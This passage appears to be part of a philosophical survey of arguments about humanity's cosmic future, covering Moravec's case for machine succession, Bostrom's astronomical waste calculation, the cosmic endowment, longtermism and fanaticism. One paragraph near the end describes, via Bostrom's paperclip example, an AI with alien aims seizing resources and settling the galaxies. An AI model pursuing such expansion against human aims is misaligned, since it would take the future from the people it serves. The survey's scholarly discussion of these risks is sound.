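Moravec wrote that the affairs of future superminds will be to human concerns as ours are to those of bacteria. He asked Platt whether anyone really wants "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". To explain his purpose in life, he first said that because "this universe is so big", its possibilities must be infinitely greater than anything we can imagine for ourselves. De Garis's Cosmists reason similarly when they call humanity one primitive species on one small planet.

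Size is a poor measure of importance, and by that measure the superminds would be unimportant too. By Moravec's figures, the visible universe has 10²² stars, so a mind made from all the matter around one of them would still be a negligible part of the whole. A defender could argue that importance depends on intelligence, and that the superminds would have far more of it than humans, but then a supermind would be just as important in a small universe.

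Moravec also told Platt that life is a set of stories, and that the future will have far more interesting ones. But a larger stage doesn't make a story better. *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)* quotes Becker's remark that "the stars are just the setting" in Star Trek, which makes the same point.

Scale matters in one respect, because a larger universe has room for more minds and more kinds of experience. That is a reason to want an inhabited universe, but human beings could be among the inhabitants. Scale is a reason to think succession ought to happen only if one already values the new minds so highly that losing the old ones hardly matters.

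### From forecast to purpose in one interview

Moravec made all three claims in his conversation with Platt. He forecast that by around 2040 robots would do every job better than people. When Platt asked whether his work was manipulative, he said that people like him might have a little influence but were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". He added that progress is inflicted on people in the same way as evolution. By the end of the interview, he described pushing towards larger possibilities as "by far the most productive use of my time".

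A mosquito's pushing is productive only if it can affect the boulder, and if it can, others can push the other way. Moravec might answer that people can't stop the boulder but can steer it by writing good laws for the robots. But whoever steers is partly responsible for where the boulder goes. When Platt asked about the rights of people who don't love progress, Moravec replied that they would get used to it and should enjoy the wealth, which doesn't address their right to refuse.

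Moravec also appealed to consent, arguing that people would be free to choose whether to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious, and finally one with greater intelligence. Each purchase might be voluntary, but someone who buys a cleaning robot hasn't agreed to machine succession, and a neighbour who refuses every model still has to live with the result. He also warned that most of us would starve if technology went backwards. That is a reason to keep existing machines, which people could do without building their own successors.

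Other writers had moved between prediction and instruction before him. The physicist J. D. Bernal, whose influence Dyson, Barrow and Tipler all acknowledged, wrote in 1929 about putting the stars to use. *Pork Pie in the Sky* quotes him as saying that the stars "cannot be allowed to continue in their own way", which is an instruction, and "will be turned into efficient heat-engines", which is a prediction. Savage told his readers that "fulfilment of our destiny requires that we join together". They can refuse to do so, which makes what he calls a destiny a goal.

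### Dyson and Hanson draw no such conclusion

Dyson took the same distances and times seriously, but he did not infer that machines would or should replace people. In *Doom Sooner or Later*, a review of Dyson's book *Imagined Worlds* (1997), Leslie reports that Dyson strongly hopes our descendants will colonise this galaxy and others. Dyson also warns in the book that "the future is unpredictable". His 1979 calculation likewise shows only what life could do under certain conditions.

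Hanson doesn't recommend the outcome he predicts. The title *Burning the Cosmic Commons* refers to how people ruin a shared resource when each gains by using it first. His reasoning would apply equally to weeds on an empty island. A reader who dislikes the race can use his model to find out what would prevent it.

### Midgley on science as salvation

In *Science As Salvation*, Midgley (1992) argues that grand visions of the future meet a need that religion used to meet. The book grew out of her Gifford Lectures, a Scottish series on religion and the natural world. Seventeenth-century scientists studied nature to celebrate God's glory, and they saw this as the destiny of the soul. God has since become less prominent, but people still use ways of thinking that once centred on him. Midgley considers myth-making a vital human function, but she objects to myths that pass for science.

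Midgley criticises the cosmic visions most directly in *The Idea of Salvation Through Science*. The article identifies two "groundless superstitions", the belief that future progress is inevitable and the belief that people are the same as computer programs. She thinks these beliefs escape notice because nobody expects superstition from scientists. Her main example is the infinite store of information at Barrow and Tipler's Omega Point. Barrow and Tipler don't explain why it would be good to have. Midgley cites Aristotle's point that people store things to use them, so storage can't be the aim of everything. She suspects that the real aim is to avoid death.

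Her objection is strong against the step from what will happen to what ought to happen, because no calculation in physics can show that a universe full of stored information is worth having. It is less fair to Dyson, whom she discusses alongside Tipler, because he never presented endless life as inevitable progress.

Tipler has the best answer to Midgley. He told Horgan that his theory follows from known physical laws, so it must be true if they are. A comforting belief can still be true, and physicists can test a prediction that sounds religious like any other. Most of the test results have contradicted Tipler's theory, but Midgley's account of why people want such a theory would apply equally if they had supported it.

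Even a correct prediction can influence what people do. Tolstoy and Midgley wrote in their review of Savage that prophecy is "always a moral and political act" because it draws attention to some possibilities and away from others. Moravec's books and interviews were acts of this kind, however small he thought his influence was.

### Becker on destiny and limits

Kurzweil presents *The Singularity Is Near* as a story about destiny. He lists milestones from the first cells to the computer and finds that they arrive faster and faster. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Becker argues that this destiny comes from the way Kurzweil reads history, because people remember recent events in detail and distant ones sparsely, so the gaps between remembered events shrink towards the present.

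Suppose someone picks one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which looks like steady acceleration. A historian in ancient Rome who followed the same rule would have found the same pattern, culminating in Roman times.

Becker also notes that most of Kurzweil's biological milestones lead towards humans, as if we were the goal of evolution, and that his list of inventions omits gunpowder and the railway. He concludes that Kurzweil has found "a purpose and trend, where none exists". Kurzweil checked his result against lists from fifteen other sources, but the people who compiled them looked back from much the same point in history as he did.

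Becker's other objection is that exponential growth always ends. According to Falk, Becker calculates that if energy use keeps growing at its current rate, it will match the Sun's whole output in 1,350 years, and the combined output of all the stars in the Milky Way a little over a thousand years later. But the speed of light would slow growth long before then.

Kurzweil answers that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Becker points out that nothing guarantees the next technology will arrive on time. In 2005 Kurzweil expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon chips once silicon reached its limits, but they had not done so when Becker wrote. Becker also cites a 2020 study by economists at Stanford and MIT, which found that keeping chips improving at the same rate took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

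These objections rule out endless growth but not a very large expansion. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that keep doubling until they cover a pond. Becker replies that they must stop at the edge, but by then they have filled the pond, and someone who hopes to fill the universe doesn't need growth to continue after it is full.

Becker's claim that "we aren't leaving Earth" is harder to defend. The Space Review's *More Everything Forever* (2025) replies that he confuses what nobody can do now with what nobody can ever do, and compares the problem to building an F-35 fighter jet in 1925. This reply also weakens Moravec's first argument, because if engineers can eventually make space habitable for people, machines are not its only possible inhabitants.

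Becker answers the argument from size without relying on any forecast. In a passage quoted by The New York Times (2025), he writes that we can find meaning in making this world a little better "regardless of the ultimate fate of the cosmos". If he is right, human concerns don't need a cosmic future to be important. But such a future might still be important in its own right, and Bostrom's 2003 calculation of the value lost through delay used the size of that future as a reason to protect humanity.

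## Bostrom's 2003 calculation of the cost of delay

Bostrom's calculation was partly a reply to an earlier one by Milan Ćirković, a Belgrade astronomer who later helped develop the aestivation hypothesis. In *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002), Ćirković asked how much humanity would lose by starting to settle space a century late. He thought the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating had made the question urgent.

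### What a century of delay costs

Ćirković explained why with a story. Astronomers in an imaginary universe believe that its expansion will go on for ever and keep slowing down, so that an infinite number of galaxies will eventually come within reach. Their equivalent of Dyson works out that life can last for ever, and nobody sees a reason to hurry. Then two supernova surveys reveal a cosmological constant. The civilisation now has an event horizon and a lowest possible temperature, so it can have only a finite number of thoughts. Every lost century reduces that number, whereas an infinite number would have stayed infinite after losing a century's worth of thoughts.

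To measure the loss, Ćirković borrowed a unit from Bostrom's work on probability. An observer-moment is a short stretch of one observer's experience. Counting observer-moments gives someone who lives for a million years more weight than someone who lives for eighty. A civilisation's total is

Θ = ∫ N(t) σ(t) dt,

where N is the number of observers at time t and σ is the average rate at which each of them has observer-moments. The integral runs from the civilisation's beginning to its end.

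For his estimate he used the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and took its light output to be 10¹² times the Sun's. He supposed that our descendants will one day use this energy to run computers. Until then, the light escapes into empty space. A century of it amounts to about 1.2 × 10⁴⁸ joules. By the Landauer limit, erasing a bit at the temperature of the sky takes 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. Ćirković used an equivalent rule and found a loss of

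ΔI = 5 × 10⁷⁰ × q × (L / 10¹² suns) × (Δt / 100 years) × (2.73 K / T) bits,

where L is the supercluster's light output, Δt the delay, T the temperature of the computers and q the fraction of the energy that does useful work. With q at a tenth, a century's delay costs 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits. Ćirković divided this by 10²³ bits, Dyson's figure for the complexity of a human being, and got 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes. He put three exclamation marks beside the equation.

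Ćirković considered this a lower limit, because the supercluster is probably a few times brighter than he assumed and other processes, such as the formation of black holes, also waste energy. He also thought that a civilisation that has not yet spread into space is more exposed to existential risks, the dangers that could wipe it out or permanently ruin its prospects, and he treated this as another reason to start early. In the expanded version of the paper, *Forecast for the Next Eon*, he added a risk factor to the integral for Θ. For the formula to work, this factor has to be the chance that the civilisation survives until time t.

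### Bostrom's lower bound

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, cited the figure of 10⁴⁶ lives per century but thought it rested on too generous an assumption. It counts all the lost entropy as if someone could have used it, and no known technology comes anywhere near doing that. Ćirković had in fact assumed an efficiency of only a tenth, but his computers would still have to run at the Landauer limit and at the temperature of the sky, which no shell of finite size around a star could do. A lower bound should rest on assumptions that are hard to dispute, so Bostrom started again from designs that engineers had already outlined:

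1. The Virgo Supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. A Matrioshka brain around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, which makes 10⁵⁵ for the whole supercluster.
3. A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second, and simulating convincing surroundings adds little. The supercluster could therefore run 10³⁸ human minds at once.
4. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay costs 10³⁸ lives.
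5. A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay costs about 3 × 10²⁸ lives. Bostrom gives the figure as about 10²⁹.

A delay today loses potential lives at this full rate, even though filling the supercluster would take many millions of years. Settlement should follow much the same course whenever it begins, so if it begins a second later, every star comes into use a second later and one more second of its light goes unused.

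Bostrom also made an estimate for people who doubt that a computer can contain a person. If 10 billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them. If each lived for a century, every second of delay would mean the loss of 3 × 10¹³ potential lives, several thousand times the present population of the Earth. The text on Bostrom's website gives the figure as "over 10¹³". A higher figure of 100 trillion (10¹⁴) is also attributed to him, for instance in *An animated introduction to longtermism*, but it would imply an average life of only 32 years.

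| Estimate | What it assumes | Lives per century of delay | Lives per second of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ćirković | Computers at the Landauer limit and 2.73 kelvin | 5 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10³⁷ |
| Bostrom, simulated minds | A Matrioshka brain around every star | 10³⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Bostrom, biological humans | 10 billion people around every star | 10²³ | 3 × 10¹³ |

The gap between the first two rows comes mostly from a confusion of units. Dyson's 10²³ bits covers only one moment of consciousness, or about a second, so dividing by it gives seconds of human life instead of lifetimes. If each life lasts a century, Ćirković's 5 × 10⁴⁶ seconds becomes about 1.6 × 10³⁷ lifetimes, a sixth of Bostrom's figure. Ćirković assumes far better computers than Bradbury's, but he also allows each person a million times as much processing per second, because Dyson's number covers the heat of a whole body. *Space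 colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a later reply to a critic of expansion, still prefers the original 10⁴⁶ to Bostrom's "conservative" 10³⁸.

Bostrom's number is slightly too high. Bradbury's 10⁴² operations a second requires the full output of the Sun, and most stars are dimmer. If 10 trillion (10¹³) stars together give off only several trillion times as much light as the Sun, as Ćirković reports, the average star is dimmer than the Sun and the total falls by a factor of two or three. Bostrom said that the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. He left out the rest of the universe partly because one supercluster was enough to make the point. He added that the larger the region, the more likely it is that another civilisation will have settled part of it before we arrive.

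### From speed to safety

Bostrom argues that the calculation does not call for the fastest possible technological progress, although it seems to. Bringing settlement forward by one second would make room for some 10²⁹ lives, and he remarks that few other good causes could compete with that. But he argues that the case for speed leaves out the chance that settlement never happens.

Let P be the probability that our descendants eventually settle the supercluster, L the number of years for which it stays usable, and v the value they would create there each year. After a delay of d years, the expected value is

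P × v × (L − d).

Suppose the delay raises the probability of success from P to P + Δ. The delay breaks even when (P + Δ)(L − d) equals PL, or

d = LΔ / (P + Δ).

Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk by one percentage point outweighs a delay of more than 10 million years. If the usable period, L, is one billion years, raising the chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent is worth a delay of up to 10 million years. If L is 10 billion years and the chance rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the increase is worth a delay of nearly 200 million years.

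The delays people can cause last years or decades. If galaxies remain usable for a billion years and success is otherwise almost certain, lowering existential risk by one part in a hundred million would justify a ten-year delay. Bostrom concluded that for a utilitarian, who wants to produce as much well-being as possible, reducing this risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

The value v cancels out of the formula for d, so the preference for safety over speed depends only on how long the future is compared with the delay. The preference is the same whether the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ simulated people or 10²³ biological ones, or holds ten thousand people on a single planet for a billion years. The astronomical numbers matter when comparing the future with present causes such as relieving poverty.

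The formula shows how much delay a given reduction in risk would justify. It doesn't by itself justify slowing down, since a delay that fails to reduce the risk is still a loss, and waiting has dangers of its own. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* gives the traditional estimate for an asteroid impact that ends humanity as about one in 10⁸ per year. A year's delay wastes only one part in 10⁹ of a billion-year future, so the expected loss from asteroids during a year of waiting is ten times the loss from unused starlight. Ćirković was right that an early start can be safer, but on Bostrom's reasoning the benefit comes almost entirely from the safety. If a new technology carried a risk of extinction much above one in 10⁸, taking an extra year to make it safer could easily be worthwhile.

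### The moral premises

The argument depends on a view about what makes an outcome good. Bostrom mainly addresses people who hold the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains. On this view, creating a happy person is good in the same way as making an existing person happier, so a life that never begins because of a delay is a loss. He assumes that these lives would be worth living. He considers this a weak assumption because most people think ordinary lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide conditions at least as good.

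The total view also requires that each life counts in full however many others there are, but Bostrom relaxes this a little. Someone who values diversity, for instance, might think an extra billion people may add less of it when 10³⁸ already exist. The loss is still enormous as long as some important part of what they value keeps adding up as the population grows. The argument also works if friendship, character or the appreciation of beauty is valued as well as pleasure, or instead of it, if more lives contain more of these goods.

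Lives must also count equally no matter when people live them. Economists usually discount the future, valuing a benefit less the later it comes, while utilitarians usually refuse to discount well-being. Bostrom says that his conclusion would hold with some discounting, but the comparison of risk and delay holds only if the discounting is extremely slight. At 1 per cent a year, delaying the whole future by a year reduces its value by about 1 per cent, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth only one year of delay instead of 10 million. A harder problem is that if our actions could affect infinitely many people, the totals that utilitarians want to compare may all be infinite. Bostrom mentions this in a footnote but sets it aside.

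Simulated people count only if a mind is a pattern that a computer can run. This premise is more explicit in the EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste than in Bostrom's paper. Rejecting it lowers his estimate of the number of lives by a factor of 10¹⁵ but leaves the rest of his argument unchanged.

### If only actual people matter

Many people reject the total view because they don't think we owe anything to someone who will never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Bostrom takes this to mean that our duties are mainly to people who exist now and to those who actually will exist. In practice, future people carry little weight on this view, because almost anything we do changes who meets whom and which children they have. Hardly any future people would have existed under a different policy, so hardly any can complain that ours made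 them worse off.

Extinction is then bad because it cuts short the lives of people who already exist. When Bostrom wrote, there were about six billion of them with some 40 years left on average, so the loss would be 240 billion years of life. He considered this loss a disaster on the same broad scale as world poverty or disease. Someone who holds this view should regard extinction as very serious but might do more good by working on another problem.

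That changes if some people now alive could live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space. Bostrom cites forecasts by Moravec, Kurzweil, Vinge and Drexler that the necessary advances might come within decades, and Freitas's work on medical nanotechnology as a possible way to stop ageing. He argues that even readers who doubt these forecasts shouldn't put the chance below 1 per cent, because technological forecasting has such a poor record. A 1 per cent chance of a billion years of subjective life is worth 10 million years on average, far more than the 40 years that people can otherwise expect.

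The argument for the person-affecting view works only if those extra years keep their value. Bostrom points out that Bill Gates doesn't seem enormously happier than people with far less money, so extra resources may soon stop making a life better. He replies that future technology could turn resources into greater mental abilities and longer lives, which might not lose their value as quickly as money does. The argument therefore relies on speculation about psychology as well as technology, whereas the argument for the total view doesn't depend on anyone now alive surviving.

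Someone with a person-affecting view who accepts all this has to balance speed against safety, since existing people may die of old age before the benefits arrive. Just under 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If nearly everything at stake for living people depends on reaching that future, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by nearly a percentage point. On the total view, with a billion-year future, a reduction of one part in a billion is enough, which is about 10 million times smaller.

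Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, developed the person-affecting side for AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". His models include progress in safety, discounting and differences in the quality of life, and under many settings launching is worthwhile despite a high probability of catastrophe. According to Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, launching at once is the best choice in some of them even if the chance of doom is 95 per cent. Haggstrom finds the exclusive focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. But Bostrom hasn't withdrawn his earlier argument. According to the opening note to the paper's forum version, he had planned to include an analysis based on minimising existential risk, but left it out because the text was already too long.

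### Where the numbers came from

The footnotes to *Astronomical Waste* connect its moral argument to the earlier visions. Bostrom took the figure of 10⁴² operations per star from Bradbury's unreviewed manuscript on Matrioshka brains, and cited Drexler's *Nanosystems* for the technology behind it. He cited Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and a 1998 paper of his own for the figure of 10¹⁷ operations per brain.

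Bostrom cited Moravec's *Robot* for a lower estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10¹⁴ operations a second. He chose the higher estimate because it makes each simulated life require more computation and so keeps the total down. With Moravec's figure, the same stars would support a thousand times as many people. Bostrom also left out Moravec's thousandfold allowance for a simulated body and surroundings, and cited his own simulation argument instead.

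Bostrom took from Ćirković the idea of stating the cost of delay in human lives per century, as well as Dyson's measure of complexity. Ćirković took the concepts of observer-moments and existential risk from Bostrom, and thanked him and Bradbury for their help. Bostrom thanked Ćirković and Hanson for comments.

Bostrom's method resembles that of Moravec, who had compared the information that a given amount of matter could store with the amount needed for a mind and its surroundings. Bostrom knew Moravec's work well, so he probably had this kind of calculation in mind, but he cites Moravec only for the brain's computing power and for technological forecasts. Hanson's influence is just as hard to establish. Bostrom's remark that other civilisations may reach distant regions first fits Hanson's work on the race for empty stars, but he does not cite that work, although Ćirković does.

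### From computation to lives worth living

Bostrom kept much of the earlier writers' engineering but changed what they counted. Ćirković counted observer-moments at first and bits by the end, and he didn't argue that either is good in itself. He conjectured that advanced civilisations tend to maximise their observer-moments, because they need observers to achieve anything else, but he called this prediction about behaviour highly uncertain. Bostrom replaced it with a claim about value, that a future is better if it contains more lives worth living for the people who live them.

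On Bostrom's measure, computation is valuable only as a means to better lives. Midgley had asked what the infinite store of information at the Omega Point would be for, and by this measure it would be worthless unless it improved someone's life. A star's worth of computers adds nothing if it affects nobody's experience, and it makes the universe worse if it is full of miserable people. De Garis had valued an artilect by its processing capacity. Bostrom's figures imply that a Matrioshka brain is worth 10²⁵ human lives if it runs 10²⁵ human minds, but he gives no way to value one enormous mind that uses the same capacity for itself.

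The change of unit also affects the case for machine succession. Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human. On the total view, machines that replaced us and led happy lives across the supercluster could count as a success, apart from the harm done to the people they replaced, but it would be an existential catastrophe if they did the same amount of computation and felt nothing. If another century of research raised the chance of building machines with happy lives by even one part in a million, the total view would favour waiting, because a century is only a ten-millionth of a billion-year future.

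## Later versions of the astronomical value argument

Bostrom's 2003 calculation covered a single supercluster and estimated the number of lives lost per second of delay. Later versions estimate what the whole reachable universe could hold. They focus less on the risk of starting late than on the risk of never starting or of filling space with the wrong things.

### The cosmic endowment

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people, Bostrom gave the name "cosmic endowment" to all the matter and energy that our descendants could ever reach. *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints his estimate, which runs as follows:

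1. Self-copying probes could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at half the speed of light, or 2 × 10²⁰ at 99 per cent of it.
2. Suppose one star in ten has a habitable planet, which supports a billion people for a billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes about 10³⁵ lives.
3. People could also live inside large rotating cylinders in space, which raises the total to about 10⁴³.
4. Computers around a star like the Sun could perform 10⁴⁷ operations a second, or 10⁶⁷ for all the stars together.
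5. A typical star shines steadily for about 10¹⁸ seconds, so the total is 10⁸⁵ operations.
6. Running a human mind for a hundred years takes some 10²⁷ operations. The endowment could therefore support 10⁵⁸ lives.

Bostrom's 2003 paper gave a figure of 10³⁸ lives per century. The new figure covers about 20 million times as many stars and 300 million centuries instead of one. He also replaced Bradbury's 10⁴² operations a second per star with 10⁴⁷, which is close to the Landauer limit for a shell at 300 kelvin. He allowed each mind ten times as much computing, which reduces the number of lives.

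The estimate assumes that no other civilisation is competing for the stars. In the grabby aliens model, each civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, which would reduce the estimate from 10⁵⁸ to between 10⁵³ and 10⁵⁶. This reduction doesn't undermine an argument that depends only on the number being huge.

Pablo (2022), in an EA Forum entry on the endowment, notes that Bostrom counts in human lives only for convenience. A commenter on the LessWrong post doubts that the count means much if the future is populated by swarms whose members have no clear identity and cannot suffer. Nobody knows how to convert such a swarm into human lives, so 10⁵⁸ is better read as a measure of computing capacity than as a population forecast.

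### What a year's delay costs

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, worked out the limits of our reach more carefully. Light that set out at the Big Bang and never stopped would eventually cover 62.9 billion light-years, measured on a map of where the galaxies are today. It has already used up 46.4 billion of them, and so we can see that far. The remaining 16.5 billion are the furthest that anything leaving now can go. A sphere of this radius contains about 20 billion galaxies with 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the part of the universe we can observe. (Armstrong and Sandberg's count was 4.1 billion, probably because they used older galaxy surveys and let their probes lose speed as they coast.)

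Each year the radius r shrinks by about one light-year. Volume grows as the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost is

3/r = 3/(16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or roughly one part in five billion. That is three galaxies a year, and thousands of stars every second. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, warns against treating this as a reason for haste, because the relative loss is what matters. A million years of waiting costs 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, and a hundred million years about 2 per cent. Only delays on the order of a billion years, which cost about 20 per cent, make a large difference. After 150 billion years nothing remains within reach except the 55 galaxies of our own group.

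Waiting is worthwhile if it improves the voyage even slightly. A civilisation whose top speed is a tenth of light speed can reach only a thousandth of the galaxies that light can. Raising the top speed from 50 to 51 per cent of light speed adds 6 per cent to the volume within reach, which would make up for a delay of about 300 million years.

In 2003 Bostrom measured the loss mainly in unused starlight, but on Ord's figures this loss may be minor. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. If a civilisation could use that energy, the starlight wasted before it arrived would be small compared with its total supply.

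Ord suspects that our share of the universe would still be finite even if dark energy faded enough to remove the event horizon, because in a large enough universe other civilisations would expand towards us from every side. Most matter may also have decayed before anyone reached the more distant places.

### The argument with smaller numbers

Strong longtermism is the view that the best options in today's most important decisions are those that are best for the far future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to show that the case for this view does not depend on enormous figures. Their benchmark is mosquito nets against malaria, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

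Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. They also try 10¹⁸, which corresponds to a one in a billion chance of settling the solar system. Their most restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, is based on ten billion people per century for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a mammal species, with no space travel and no digital minds. Their scenarios come from *How many lives does the future hold?* by Newberry (2021), who thinks the expected number is nearer 10³⁰.

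The table gives the expected number of lives, or their equivalent in value, that $100 would save.

| Use of the money | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the restricted estimate, only AI safety does more good per dollar than bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose that a billion dollars would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. They mean both guesses to be cautious but concede that they have no hard evidence for them. The figures for asteroid defence are much better grounded, but it beats bed nets only if the future is larger than the restricted estimate assumes. The argument therefore depends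 less on cosmic numbers than before, but more on judgements about AI.

They count digital minds as people for this purpose, provided they are conscious and have a moral status at least comparable to ours. They consider this likely enough to matter, because the leading theories of mind don't tie consciousness to biology. Including digital minds raises the capacity of a settled Milky Way from 10³⁶ lives to 10⁴⁵. The forum post *Digital minds are most of what matters* concludes that nearly all expected future minds are digital, even for someone who is fairly sure that such minds are impossible. With Bostrom's figures, a one in a million chance that digital minds are possible still contributes 10⁵² expected lives, a billion times as many as all the biological people who could live in space habitats. Critics of arguments based on tiny probabilities object to this kind of multiplication.

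### Late, failed and bad expansion

Expansion can start late, fail to happen, or happen and produce little of value. Let P be the chance that it happens and q the value of the result, as a share of the best that was possible. After a delay of t years, the expected value is roughly

P × q × (1 − t / 5 billion),

as long as t is small. If P is 80 per cent and q is 10 per cent, a year's delay costs a five-billionth of the total. Lowering P by one percentage point costs an eightieth of it, and lowering q by one point costs a tenth.

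MacAskill used the same illustrative values for P and q in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that the Oxford research group Forethought published in August 2025. Raising P from 80 to 100 per cent would add 2 per cent of the best possible value, while raising q from 10 to 100 per cent would add 72 per cent. The second problem is therefore 36 times as large as the first. This result depends heavily on his choice of 10 per cent for q. If q were 90 per cent, extinction would be the larger problem.

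He and Fin Moorhouse defend a low value in *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays. A future might be rich, free and peaceful and still lose most of its value through one moral mistake, such as treating conscious machines as tools. If a future's value is the product of five independent factors and it gets each one half right, only a thirty-second of the value remains. People with different aims might still do well by trading. Those who mainly want a good life near home could leave the distant galaxies to those who care about scale. Such deals work only if nobody can take everything or profit from threats.

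The argument then became part of the case for AI safety, because a large future is worth protecting only if what fills it has value. Bostrom placed his estimate of the endowment in a chapter on how an AI could take over. More resources help with almost any goal, so an AI with aims unlike ours would have as much reason to settle the galaxies as we would, even if its only goal were to make paperclips, as in his toy example. Such an expansion would succeed by every measure that Tipler, Moravec or de Garis used, but there might be nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom compares the happiness of each possible life to a teardrop of joy and adds that we must make sure they really are tears of joy. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin argue that conscious machines might be very important for how well the future goes. Safety work in this broad sense therefore has to address both whether machines do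 what people want and whether any of them can suffer.

If q is below zero, meaning that settled galaxies would contain more misery than happiness, a larger expansion is worse and every year of delay is a gain. Greaves and MacAskill point out that work on making the future better is still worthwhile in that case, because it improves a civilisation that will exist anyway.

### Who would own the galaxies

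Whoever controls the expansion into space may decide what fills it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it has no rules for dividing the resources extracted there. A 2015 US law lets American companies keep what they mine in space.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse listed space governance among the problems that advanced AI could make urgent. The Sun emits about two billion times as much light as the Earth receives, so a country or company that captured even a small part of that light could outgrow all its rivals without attacking anyone. They suggest that a settled star beyond the solar system may be easier to defend than to conquer, in which case the first arrivals could keep it indefinitely. Hanson also assumed that first arrivals keep their stars in his race for empty stars.

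Dividing the reachable galaxies equally would give everyone now alive about two. Few people would notice if they received half that, so there should be plenty of room to bargain before anyone launches. After launch, distance would make an agreement hard to revise. On Ord's figures, a ship can travel at most 8.2 billion light-years and still send a signal home. He expects the outposts to lose all contact with one another eventually, and thinks it important to set them off in a good direction before then. A hundred-year ban on launches to other stars, to allow time for agreement, would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by about one part in 50 million, but it would be hard to enforce because a single launch could break it.

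### Tiny chances of enormous value

If 10⁵⁸ lives are at stake, an action with a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of saving them is worth 100 million lives in expectation. It would outrank almost any ordinary good deed, even though it would almost certainly achieve nothing. Greaves and MacAskill give a less extreme example, a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, yet most of us would think it at least permissible to save the thousand. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always requires taking such gambles.

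Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard fanaticism is to avoid. Suppose someone can save a thousand people for certain, and then gets an offer that lowers the chance by 1 per cent but multiplies the number saved by ten. This seems well worth taking. After about 2,750 such offers, the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. A person who rejects the final gamble but keeps consistent preferences must refuse one of the offers, even though each offer barely lowers the chance of success and saves ten times as many people if it succeeds.

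A different way out appears in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He starts from a rule that hardly anyone rejects: choose an option if, for every level of total value, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better one. Taken alone, this rule settles few choices. But the value of everything else in the universe is extremely uncertain, partly because nobody knows how big the universe is. One estimate he cites puts it at no less than 251 times the volume within which galaxies recede more slowly than light. If this background value B has a smooth and very wide distribution with density f, adding an uncertain benefit X changes the chance of reaching a level x by about

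f(x) × E[X],

where E[X] is the expected benefit. The option with the larger expected benefit then has the better chance at every level. The approximation fails when the prize is very large compared with the spread of B, so the rule doesn't require anyone to accept the most extreme gambles. This gives longtermists much of what they want, but the answer depends on how heavy the tails of B are.

Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the relevant chances aren't that small. On their figures, spending a billion dollars lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, and people take precautions against smaller dangers, such as by wearing a helmet on a long bicycle ride. The reply is weaker for individual donors. If society needed ten billion dollars for the same effect, someone who gave $10,000 would have only a one in 100 billion chance of changing the outcome. Greaves and MacAskill name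 fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

### Continuing risk shrinks the expected future

A vast future is worth little now if humanity is unlikely to live to see it. David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubted that humans could last a billion years, works this out in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and ends in extinction with the same probability r. The expected value of the future is then

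v × (1 − r)/r.

A risk of 1 per cent per century leaves an expected future of 99 centuries. At 20 per cent, it leaves only four.

Surviving this century is worth v/r, which counts this century and everything expected after it. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so the benefit is fr × v/r, or fv. Even eliminating the risk this century (f = 1) is therefore worth no more than v, the value of one century of human life. In this model, the belief that extinction is likely conflicts with the belief that preventing it has astronomical value, although people who hold the first usually conclude the second.

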